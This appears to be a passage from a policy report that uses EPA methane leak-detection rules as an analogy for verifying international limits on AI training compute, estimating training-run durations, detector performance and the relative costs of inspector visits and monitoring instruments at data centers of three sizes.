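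The public can comment on EPA's proposed changes to its methane rule until 16 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane and VOC Regulations* (2026). EPA has also postponed several of the rule's deadlines, and environmental groups have challenged the delay in court. Duane Morris' *EPA's Second Round Of Methane Rollbacks* (2026) warns that if the groups win, companies could face the original deadlines with little notice.

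### How simulations compare leak programs

EPA based the frequencies in its table on the Fugitive Emissions Abatement Simulation Toolkit (FEAST), an open-source model for comparing leak detection programs. LDAR-Sim, from the University of Calgary, is a similar model that includes details such as crews' travel and bad weather.

Both models simulate a field of many sites over several years. Leaks start at random, and their sizes are drawn from a distribution based on measurements. Survey crews visit on schedule, or sensors take readings, and the chance that a visit or reading finds a leak depends on the leak's size. The leak continues until a crew repairs it. The modeler runs several leak detection programs on the same field and compares how much gas each saves and what it costs.

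EPA used FEAST to find which combinations of survey frequency and sensitivity would match its standard surveys. It found that adding a yearly camera survey to the more sensitive methods helped little. With the least sensitive methods, the camera survey achieved most of the reduction, so EPA dropped a proposed option for methods that find only leaks above 30 kg per hour. Varying the camera's maximum chance of finding a leak between 70% and 100% made no appreciable difference, probably because a leak that one survey misses is usually still there at the next. A short violation is over before the next inspection, so the detection probability p matters much more in an arms control model.

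EPA's table, derived from FEAST, treats programs as equivalent if they save about the same amount of gas, so operators can choose the cheapest. A small example with assumed numbers shows how costs affect that choice. Suppose that every year, each of 100 sites develops a leak of 1 kg per hour, and one of them also develops a leak of 100 kg per hour. Repairs take ten days. A camera survey costs $600, a flight costs $100 per site, and a set of sensors costs $10,000 a year. Flights find only the large leak. Cameras and sensors find both kinds, and sensors take a day to do so.

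| Program | Yearly cost per site | Gas lost per site, one large leak a year | Gas lost per site, ten large leaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four camera surveys | $2,400 | 2.7 tonnes | 14.7 tonnes |
| Twelve flights and one camera survey | $1,800 | 5.2 tonnes | 10.7 tonnes |
| Sensors | $10,000 | 0.5 tonnes | 2.9 tonnes |

With one large leak a year, about twice as much gas escapes with flights as with camera surveys. With ten, flights cost less than camera surveys and less gas escapes. Compared with camera surveys, sensors cost about $3,500 for each extra tonne they save with one large leak a year, and about $650 with ten.

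#### A few large leaks

The frequency of large leaks is therefore a crucial but poorly known input. Large, irregular events cause almost 50% of the industry's methane emissions, according to studies that EPA cited in 2024. But the agency left intermittent events out of its FEAST runs because it had little data on them and planned to deal with them separately. Its Super Emitter Program was to let certified outsiders report any release above 100 kg per hour. National Law Review's *EPA’s Second OOOOb/c Proposal* (2026) reports that EPA now proposes to end the program because it lacked adequate information on how common such events are and how long they last.

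The cost models in this report give every violation the same loss, L. If a few violations do most of the harm, the inspectorate should choose the regime that finds those soonest, even if it misses many small ones. Frequent, crude checks may then be better than rare, thorough ones. Such checks work for methane because the most harmful leaks are also the easiest to detect. An AI inspectorate can't assume this about violations, because a forbidden training run on declared chips can look much like ordinary work however large it is.

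### What blind tests found

Colorado State University runs a test site, the Methane Emissions Technology Evaluation Center (METEC), where staff release gas at known rates. Vendors install their sensors and report what they detect without knowing when or where the releases happen. According to *Performance Evaluation of Fixed-Point Continuous Monitoring Systems*, the METEC tests of 2022 to 2024 are known as the most comprehensive of this type.

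Illonze (2026), in *Student Research Page*, defines the main measures. The detection limit is the release rate that a system has a 90% chance of detecting. The false negative rate is the share of releases that it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of its reports that match no release. A vendor can improve one measure at the expense of another, for example by reporting every small rise in the readings. Illonze found that vendors tried harder to balance the measures in 2023 than in 2022.

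One campaign tested 13 systems over 12 weeks, with releases of 0.08 to 6.75 kg per hour that lasted between 18 minutes and eight hours. Only six demonstrated a detection limit, ranging from 0.5 to 6.7 kg per hour. Five of the six had false positive rates between 8% and 19%, and four missed between 8% and 34% of releases. The lowest detection limit was slightly above the 0.40 kg per hour that EPA requires, but the difference was within the margin of error. A leak that lasts for weeks should be easier to find than these short releases. Cheptonui (2026) reports in *Student Research Summary* that the release rate significantly affected the chance of detection for 12 systems.

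The result also depends on how testers count detections. *Performance Assessment of the Earthview BluBird Continuous Emission Monitoring System* analyzes a commercial sensor system in the 2024 tests, where an experiment could include several releases. The system detected at least one release in 91% of experiments but only 69% of all releases. Its detection limit was 0.64 kg per hour when counted by experiment and between 3.94 and 9.04 kg per hour when counted by release. A buyer who saw only the per-experiment limit might think the system at least six times as sensitive as a buyer who saw only the per-release limit.

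Vendors' own figures tend to be favorable. Project Canary's *METEC ADED Testing Results* (2022) reports that its system detected 94% of releases, with no false detections from outside the site. Qube, another vendor, says its detection probability for leaks below 5 kg per hour would exceed 90% within about an hour. Even a day would be short compared with the 46 days that a leak lasts on average before a quarterly survey, so the sensors' weak point is missed leaks rather than slow detection.

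#### From the test site to working sites

Sensors seem to do worse at real facilities than in controlled tests. NETL (2024), prepared for a project review at the US National Energy Technology Laboratory, reports on tests in which a team released gas from a portable rig at 11 working sites. It concludes that "field performance does not align with METEC controlled testing" and that there "might be some signal, some of the time". Working sites also emit gas in normal operation, which can hide a leak or look like one. *Point Sensor Networks Struggle to Detect and Quantify Short Controlled Releases* adds that safety restrictions usually keep the sensors at the edge of the site, away from the equipment. METEC has since changed its protocol to include operational emissions and more complex leaks.

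These results suggest how far a cost model can go wrong if it uses a vendor's figure. On the worked example's $400,000 budget, instruments with a 95% chance of detection beat random visits for violations shorter than 156 days. That threshold falls to 122 days if the chance is 91%, and to 52 days if it is 69% (calculated). The BluBird results don't apply directly to a violation that lasts for weeks, but they show that one set of tests can support very different inputs.

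The false positive rates can't go straight into a cost model either, because they depend on how many real releases the testers made. Suppose a system sends 100 reports in a 12-week test and ten are false, a false positive rate of 10%. If false reports kept coming at the same pace at a site where nothing is wrong, the system would send about 43 a year, and its false positive rate would be 100%. At $50,000 for each resulting visit, those reports would cost over $2 million a year. An inspectorate should therefore ask vendors for the number of false alarms per year, measured at a site that is operating normally.

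### Leaks do not hide

The methane evidence has a limit that more tests of the same kind can't remove, because an operator planning a violation can choose its timing. A leak starts regardless of the survey schedule and usually continues until someone repairs it. EPA can therefore publish the survey frequency, and a missed leak releases only another three months of gas.

Such an operator could exploit several of the rule's tolerances. The permitted 10% downtime is about 36 days a year, enough for the month-long violation in the worked example. The baseline may be up to ten times the 90-day limit, or 16 kg per hour, so an operator could raise it by emitting more during the 30 days of measurement. A data center operator could similarly run unusually heavy workloads while inspectors measured its baseline. EPA's main safeguards are the inspection before the baseline period and the operator's own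 records, but an AI inspectorate could not rely on those records.

The blind tests are also easier than what an inspectorate would face, because METEC's staff do not try to defeat the sensors. A test for data centers would need a team that tries to hide forbidden computation from the instruments, and a count of how often it succeeds.

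## How long a prohibited computation lasts and what it leaves behind

A methane leak continues until someone repairs it. Violations at a data center vary much more in how long they last and what they leave behind. A prohibited training run ends once it has produced a model, sometimes within hours. A prohibited model that serves customers has to keep running for as long as it serves them. Chips that leave the building, or enter it undeclared, stay missing or undeclared until someone counts the chips.

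| Violation | Duration (d) | Evidence a later visit could find | What inspectors must recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training run | Hours to months | Files and records, if the operator keeps them | That the chips are training a model, and how large the run is |
| Forbidden model run as a service | Months or longer | Files, records and people who used it | Which model the chips are running |
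| Chips removed or secretly added | Until a count or search finds it | The mismatch itself | That the chips present differ from the declared list |

### The length of a training run

Chips rarely reach their peak speed, because they wait for data and for one another. The share of peak speed they achieve is the utilization. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have cloud providers calculate each customer's computation as peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips. Solving for the time gives

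d = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilization)

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed utilization of 40%, 1,000 H100-equivalents do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table applies the same calculation to four thresholds.

| Size of run | Source of the threshold | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
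|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act: extra duties for developers | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | US reporting rule, revoked in January 2025 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

Training runs for real models span most of this range. DeepSeek-R1 would take 12 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues put at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take 14 (calculated). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, which would occupy 100,000 H100-equivalents for 145 days. This is one of the largest public estimates for a model released in 2025. A ban starting at 10²⁴ FLOP therefore covers runs that a large site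 can finish between weekly visits, while a ban set near the largest runs of 2025 covers violations that last for months.

When Scher and colleagues estimated the cost of training runs, they assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which makes an H100 about twice as fast, and 50% utilization. Using those assumptions here would divide every duration in the table by 2.5. An inspectorate should probably plan for the shorter times, because it can't choose the operator's software.

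Negotiators also have to decide which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If an agreement doesn't say which number it limits, the parties may end up disputing honest runs near the threshold.

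The chips counted in the formula may be spread across more than one building. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across several sites with little loss of efficiency. They therefore want rules to cover small data centers too. By contrast, the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (calculated).

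Prohibited computations at the largest sites will also take less and less time if the sites keep growing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the amount of computation used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. If the threshold stays fixed, a visit schedule that is frequent enough this year could be far too infrequent in two years.

### Services and missing chips

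*Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months. One of its sample rules would allow wide release of a powerful model only after tests of whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. A service that breaks such a rule runs long enough for inspectors to visit several times.

A prohibited inference service is hard to recognize because permitted services also run inference, and the racks look equally busy. If inspectors can't see the software, their per-visit detection probability, p, is close to zero however often they come. If they can read the code and identify the model, the 0.8 of the worked example is a reasonable assumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reading the code takes little new technology but exposes secrets. The service's staff and customers may also talk,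 and a whistleblower program can start without any new equipment.

For missing chips, d ends only when inspectors count, so the loss they need to notice depends on how much the missing chips could compute before the next count. At the assumed speed and utilization, doing 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 80 H100-equivalents in a year, 320 in a quarter and 950 in a month. Inspectors who count once a year therefore have to notice a loss of 80 chips, and those who count every quarter a loss of 320. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 95% chance of noticing takes about 3,700 random checks in a yearly count or about 940 in each quarterly one. The work per year is nearly the same, so the inspectorate can choose the frequency for other reasons, such as travel costs. The much stricter 16-chip limit takes several times as many checks.

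Inspectors can't find secretly added chips by sampling from a list, because no list includes them. They have to search the building, and cameras at the doors help detect only chips brought in after recording starts. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ordinary fences and cameras should be enough if both sides can monitor them.

### Evidence left after a run

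After a training run ends, inspectors might look for logs, the model itself or power records. The value of each depends on who made it.

Cloud providers already log which customer used which chips, for how long, and often how much power they drew. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as deployable now, although they cover one provider at a time and leave out companies that own their machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would have providers report each customer's total twice a year. This works well when the suspect is the customer, because the provider wants accurate bills and the customer can't edit the records. If the suspect is the operator, or a government that controls it, the log is only part of the operator's declaration, so trace persistence, e, is zero however long the operator promises to keep its files.

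The finished model is the most durable evidence, since the developer did the run to get it. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, may stay in storage for years. But inspectors at a data center can examine only files that are stored there and that they have permission to open, and the weights contain no reliable date or FLOP count. To connect a model with a run, inspectors need a training transcript, which consists of copies of the model saved at different stages of training, along with the data, settings and random numbers used. MIRI's report rates a registry of such transcripts as feasible within a year. Such a registry can prove that a declared run matched the operator's description, but it would contain no transcript of an undeclared run.

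One advantage of power records is that an electricity company may hold them, but billing records average consumption over minutes or hours. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and that a meter must take at least two readings a second to show the pattern. Billing records therefore show that a site was busy but little about why. Total consumption does not help much either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computation, though re-running the declared work tightens that limit.

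For a training run, a cost model should set e to zero unless the site has a recorder that the inspectorate trusts. A power meter needs little storage. Two readings a second make 63 million a year, or about half a gigabyte at eight bytes each (calculated). Records of the traffic between chips are much larger. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would tap a cluster's network and process the traffic into evidence that both sides could check later.

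### Instruments and their readiness

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how feasible each instrument is and how much research and development it still needs. The ratings in the table date from November 2024.

| Measure | What it observes | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at a visit | Identifiers of the chips present | High | Under 1 year |
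| Monitored fence and doors | Everything that enters or leaves | High | Under 2 years |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Cables and network equipment | High | Under 1 year |
| Power signatures of approved work | Power draw, compared with earlier recordings | High | Under 2 years |
| Sampled re-computation | Segments of declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Memory contents and traffic | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

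Of these, the limits on links between chips are the most interesting for an inspectorate that relies on visits. Large training runs usually split the data among many groups of chips, which must keep exchanging their results, while groups that answer questions in text can work almost independently. If the network lets chips communicate quickly only within a group of, say, 128, the site can still serve customers but can't efficiently train a large model. Inspectors then check cables and switches, which they can photograph and seal, and which stay in place between visits. A violation would require changing this equipment, whereas without the limits it could last seven hours and leave nothing behind. However, the limits could rule out permitted work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication would make them less effective.

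Sampled re-computation checks declared work after the fact. The operator hands over the transcript, and a data center trusted by both sides repeats randomly chosen segments and compares the results. If a share q of the declared segments is false and inspectors re-run k segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. In a method called compute accounting, inspectors then add up the verified work and check whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a violation.

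For a site that runs all year at 40% utilization, a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a small share of the year's computation. The last column of the next table assumes that the operator declared the run as something else and that re-running a falsely declared segment always exposes it. All figures are calculated.

| H100-equivalents at the site | FLOP in a year | Share taken by a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Segments to re-run for a 90% chance |
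|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.9% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.8% | 290 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.08% | 2,900 |

At the largest site, the inspectorate has to account for more than 99.9% of the year's computation. Repeated calculations, which increased the total by half in MIRI's example, could hide a gap many times larger than the remaining 0.1%. Compute accounting therefore suits small sites and high thresholds. At a large site with a low threshold, the inspectorate also needs an instrument that recognizes training while it happens.

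### Telling training from other work

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power data. Four papers have since reported some.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took once-a-second readings of power, temperature, memory use and other measures that Nvidia chips already report. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data on nine models of chip, covering training, inference and unrelated work such as rendering. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases of disguised training that it had not seen before. The operator controls the software that the readings pass through, so the method depends on chips that can protect the readings from tampering.

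An external probe avoids that dependence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor to the power cable of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They also tested the classifier on four kinds of disguised training, each time leaving that kind out of its training data. It caught at least 99% of three kinds but only 48% to 88% of the fourth. An additional rule raised that to at least 98%.

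Both studies trained a classifier to recognize AI training. MIRI's report had suggested instead that inspectors read the code once, record the power draw of approved work, and investigate any later departure from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

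The recording of approved work is the weak point. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, which at least exposes the mistake. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the code access, which MIRI hoped in its report to make brief, more closely than any other part, and they must repeat it whenever the site's software changes substantially.

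Putting a probe on every chip would require a large installation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham instead simulated a single meter for a whole facility, using a statistical method that tracks the once-a-second rhythm as it drifts.

| Study | Measured on | Training detected | False alarms | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings, nine models | 98.9% of runs | 3.06% of other runs | 43% to 87% in the hardest cases |
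| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% accuracy over all recordings | Included in the accuracy | 48% to 88% in the hardest case, at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | At least 99.9% of windows | One in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% of five-minute observations | 1% of observations | At least 87% of runs observed for a day |

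As with the methane sensors, these rates have to be converted to alarms per year for use in a cost model. One alarm in 8.8 hours is about 1,000 a year for each chip, or ten million for a site with 10,000 chips (calculated). A single alarm is too little data for a reliable rate, but even a rate one hundredth as high would be unworkable if a person had to check every alarm. A large training run should set off many probes at once, so the inspectorate could ignore isolated alarms. That helps only if false alarms on different chips are unrelated. The false alarm in Kimpson's test came from an idle chip, and thousands of chips may go idle together at a real site.

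The facility meter looks better on false alarms when its readings are tested over a full day. Testing every five minutes at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,050 false alarms a year. Over a full day, Kimpson and colleagues could lower the rate to 0.1% and still catch at least 87% of runs under the strongest disguise they tried. One test a day would then give a false alarm about every three years (calculated), fewer than the one a year assumed in the cost ledger. The day-long result doesn't cover a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 chips, which would finish in seven hours.

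These numbers come from simulated power data, and no one has published a test of the method at a real site with many chips. Other work with a regular rhythm also triggers the detector, so a site that does a lot of it would have a much higher false-alarm rate. The single-chip studies used real hardware, but each study that recorded with a probe used only one H200. The 95% detection rate assumed for instruments in the worked example is plausible for undisguised training. It is a guess for an operator determined to hide the training, and the methane sensors' drop in performance outside the test site is a reason to expect a lower rate at first.

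### When states could rely on these checks

Published proposals rely heavily on human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which a state can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. Five include tamper-proof cameras, four include sensors outside the chips, and only three include re-running declared work.

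In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify rules on data center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build a data center that both sides have verified. MIRI's report, however, says that with enough political will, verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, although most of the mechanisms it proposes are years from being ready.

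Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what states will reveal. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may cover the work of militaries and intelligence agencies, which would never let a foreign inspector read their code. MIRI's report relies on physical inspections and access to make up for missing technology. A government willing to open its software could accept checks almost immediately, while an unwilling one would have to wait for instruments that can check without revealing anything.

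Estimates of that wait also vary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own computation, and another four years for enough of them to spread. It finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Equipment added to existing chips could come sooner. MIRI's report estimates that a secure processor that sits beside the chip could be ready in under two years. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes fitting network taps to existing data centers and re-running the declared work twice, with each side supplying computers it trusts for one of the runs. Comparing the two results could remove the need for a data center that both sides trust, one of the two things Harack and colleagues say are missing.

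Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites. They consider control inside a monitored facility achievable even at low thresholds and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They are confident partly because, as a last resort, the power can be cut to any site that inspectors can't verify. Cutting the power is reliable, but it stops everything the site produces, and they leave commercial objections out of their analysis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious and warns that operators could probably get around both chip-based and external devices until research advances.

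Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would start with ongoing physical access to the chips, and mechanisms built into the chips would later allow fewer inspections. In the early years, most of the cost of continuous monitoring would then be for resident staff, as it was at the missile factories in Votkinsk and Magna.

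## Results for small, medium and large data centers

An AI agreement that starts with on-site inspections needs inspectors whom AI companies also want to hire. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap raises the cost of a visit. The other cost inputs are lost computing time and the price of instruments, which both increase with the size of the site.

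The three sites below have 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts of power, so the sites would draw roughly 1, 10 and 100 megawatts. Sites with newer chips would draw less, because those chips do more work per megawatt.

### The price of a visit

The cost ledger for a visit uses a rate of $1,000 per staff-day, or $220,000 for a year of 220 working days. About half of that is pay, in the IAEA range, and the rest is benefits and office costs. With the same overheads, a specialist paid $500,000 a year costs about $2,800 a day (calculated). Making one of the two inspectors such a specialist adds $18,000 to the cost of a visit, and a specialist paid $3 million a year would add $132,000.

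The ledger also included $6,000 for lost operating time, which the next few paragraphs replace with an estimate based on chip prices. Without that $6,000, a visit to check seals costs $44,000. A visit to examine what the chips are computing needs the specialist and costs $62,000.

#### What an hour of lost computing costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt American data center. It estimates that opening a year late costs the owner more than $500 million, which works out to about $1.4 million a day.

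The cost of a late opening is a poor proxy for the cost of an inspection. An owner that opens late also buys its chips later and pays no electricity bills in the meantime, so most of the loss comes from receiving the same income a year later. An inspection stops chips that the owner has already bought, and the owner may never recover the income from those hours. In the same model, revenue at full capacity is nearly $200 million a month, or $6.6 million a day (calculated), which is almost five times the proxy.

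Rental prices provide a second check. The table applies each price to 100,000 chips that customers use 70% of the time, the utilization rate in the Carnegie model.

| Price of one H100 for an hour | Lost revenue per day (calculated) |
|---|---|
| About $2 (Chinese bid in October 2026, at an assumed seven yuan to the dollar) | $3.4 million |
| $3 (top of the market range in August 2026) | $5.0 million |
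| $4.50 (Nebius, a cloud company, from October 2026) | $7.6 million |

Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports the bid as 88,000 yuan a month for a server, or about 15 yuan per chip-hour if the server holds eight chips. The market range is from the data firm Silicon Data, as reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), and the Nebius price is from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

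The calculations below use $3, so a one-hour stop costs $2,100 at the small site, $21,000 at the medium one and $210,000 at the large one. The true loss may be higher. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that a 256-chip unit serving customers could earn $100,000 a day, which is almost eight times its rent. An operator that can rent replacement chips loses only the rent, but one that can't loses all the earnings.

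Lost computing is also getting more expensive. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35% between January and September 2026, and that rents for the newer H200 rose 160%. A visit price fixed in a treaty could soon be out of date.

### The price of instruments

Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, are the only instruments that could monitor computation and have an itemized public cost estimate. Cankaya priced taps for every line that leaves a site of 200,000 chips, allowing for 100 times the expected traffic. The parts are about 150 programmable processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. The site cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps add about 0.01% to its cost.

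Traffic between the chips is far heavier. For each unit of 256 chips, worth about $12 million, a device that samples this traffic at random would cost about $25,000. Taps on the links to the storage system would cost another 0.3% to 0.5% of the unit's price, although an appendix to the same estimate gives 0.6% to 0.75%. The table assumes $50,000 for the taps, which is within the lower range.

Verification servers, which re-run samples of the declared work, have no published price, so the table uses $46,500 per chip, the cost per chip of the $9.3 billion site. Their assumed size is 1% of the chips at each site, with a minimum of 16 chips so that each side can have its own server. The costs of cameras, power meters, data review, false alarms and repairs follow the earlier worked example, at a fixed $200,000 a year plus $10,000 for each device.

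| Instruments | Basis | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps on outgoing lines | Cankaya's estimate, with an assumed minimum of $20,000 | $20,000 | $44,000 | $443,000 |
| Taps on internal links | Cankaya's estimate | $293,000 | $2.9 million | $29.3 million |
| Verification servers | Assumed | $744,000 | $4.7 million | $46.5 million |
| Total purchase | Calculated | $1.1 million | $7.6 million | $76.2 million |
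| Purchase and upkeep, per year | Calculated | $0.35 million | $2.5 million | $24.9 million |
| Cameras, meters and running costs, per year | Assumed | $0.26 million | $0.40 million | $0.83 million |
| Total per year | Calculated | $0.61 million | $2.9 million | $25.8 million |

The yearly figures spread the cost of the taps and servers over four years at 5% interest and add 4.5% for upkeep. The period is four years because operators keep their chips that long in the Carnegie model, and the taps have to match the network the chips use.

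These totals are rough because nobody has published the cost of a data center with the whole set of monitoring equipment installed. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data center, which would replace most of the assumptions with actual costs.

### Results for three violations

The grid requires a 90% chance of detection and assumes that the instruments can achieve it. Visits happen at random times, and each has an 80% chance of finding an ongoing violation.

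The forbidden training run takes 10²⁴ FLOP, uses the whole site and leaves no traces. It lasts 29 days at the small site, 2.9 days at the medium one and seven hours at the large one. An operator gains little by using only some of its chips. With a tenth of them, the run takes ten times as long, and inspectors who look at 22 randomly chosen chips still have a 90% chance of picking at least one used in the run.

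The forbidden service runs for an assumed 90 days. To detect missing chips, inspectors check 90% of the seals once a year, with one seal on each rack of 100 chips. Without seals, an operator could remove chips after one count and return them before the next. Cameras and door monitors are the only instruments needed to detect missing chips. Each visit that examines computation stops the whole site for an assumed hour, but checking seals doesn't interrupt operations.

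Training runs at the two larger sites are too short for traveling teams to be practical. The medium site needs about one check a day and the large site about ten, so the grid uses resident inspectors. Keeping two inspectors at the medium site every day takes four people, and keeping two at the large site at all hours takes ten. Half of each team are specialists, and the site provides an escort. The teams cost $2.4 million a year at the medium site and $6.0 million at the large site, including $200 a day per inspector for living expenses but excluding any lost computing.

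| Violation | Chips at the site | Checks a year | Visits or resident team, per year | Instruments, per year | Cheaper regime and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 1,000 | 36 | $2.3 million | $0.61 million | Instruments, 3.8 times |
| | 10,000 | 363 | $10.0 million | $2.9 million | Instruments, 3.5 times |
| | 100,000 | 3,631 | $768 million | $25.8 million | Instruments, 30 times |
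| Service | 1,000 | 12 | $0.77 million | $0.61 million | Instruments, 1.3 times |
| | 10,000 | 12 | $1.0 million | $2.9 million | Visits, 2.9 times |
| | 100,000 | 12 | $3.3 million | $25.8 million | Visits, 7.9 times |
| Missing chips | 1,000 | 1 | $44,000 | $260,000 | Visits, 6 times |
| | 10,000 | 1 | $44,000 | $400,000 | Visits, 9 times |
| | 100,000 | 1 | $44,000 | $830,000 | Visits, 19 times |

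Almost all of the $768 million comes from lost computing time. Ten one-hour stops a day would leave the largest site idle 41% of the time, and no operator would agree to that.

If an agreement covers short training runs, detecting them accounts for nearly the whole cost of verification, even if the agreement bans all three activities. Inspectors who come often enough to catch a short training run will also catch a 90-day service, and so will instruments that record the computation.

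For a service at the small site, instruments and visits cost nearly the same. If inspectors also have to test the instruments four times a year, at $44,000 a trip, instruments cost slightly more than visits.

At the largest site, visits to check for missing chips probably cost more than the figure in the grid. Assuming 5% of the chips need repair each year, technicians open about 14 racks a day and break a seal each time. Somebody has to watch the repairs, and cameras are probably the cheapest way to do that.

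#### Other thresholds and smaller sites

A higher limit on training would favor visits. At 10²⁵ FLOP, every run takes ten times as long. The small site then needs four visits a year, which cost about $0.26 million, less than continuous monitoring. At the medium site, both regimes cost roughly $3 million.

Visits also cost less than monitoring at very small sites, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes so long there that few visits are needed. With these inputs, the threshold is about 220 chips (calculated). Visits are still expensive for sites that small. A 100-chip site is worth about $4.7 million and would need four visits a year, which together cost about 5% of its value. Moving small clusters into larger monitored buildings, as Scher and colleagues propose, would spread the fixed costs over more chips.

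### Changing the uncertain prices

The next table multiplies and divides the instruments' whole yearly cost by ten. Its last column assumes that visits stop no computing.

| Violation | Chips | Grid result | Instruments cost ten times as much | Instruments cost a tenth as much | Visits stop no computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 1,000 | Instruments | Visits | Instruments | Instruments |
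| | 10,000 | Instruments | Visits | Instruments | Visits, just |
| | 100,000 | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments | Visits |
| Service | 1,000 | Instruments | Visits | Instruments | Instruments |
| | 10,000 | Visits | Visits | Instruments | Visits |
| | 100,000 | Visits | Visits | Instruments | Visits |
| Missing chips | 1,000 | Visits | Visits | Instruments | Visits |
| | 10,000 | Visits | Visits | Instruments, just | Visits |
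| | 100,000 | Visits | Visits | Visits | Visits |

Only the last row has the same result in every column. In the other rows, the ranking depends on prices that nobody yet knows to within a factor of ten.

In the least likely case, the instruments cost ten times as much, and the taps and servers would cost 16% of the largest site's value and 23% of the smallest site's. In a separate overview of the whole system, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring that costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At 16% to 23%, governments would more likely go without monitoring than buy the instruments.

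Much cheaper instruments are plausible. An operator can only send instructions to its chips and collect the results over lines that cross the edge of the building, so perfect taps on those lines would in principle make the internal taps unnecessary. A set with only these edge taps, cameras and one power meter for the building would cost about $0.27 million a year at the small site, $0.41 million at the medium one and $0.98 million at the large one (calculated). For a training run, it would be cheaper than inspectors at every size, even if their visits did not interrupt any computing.

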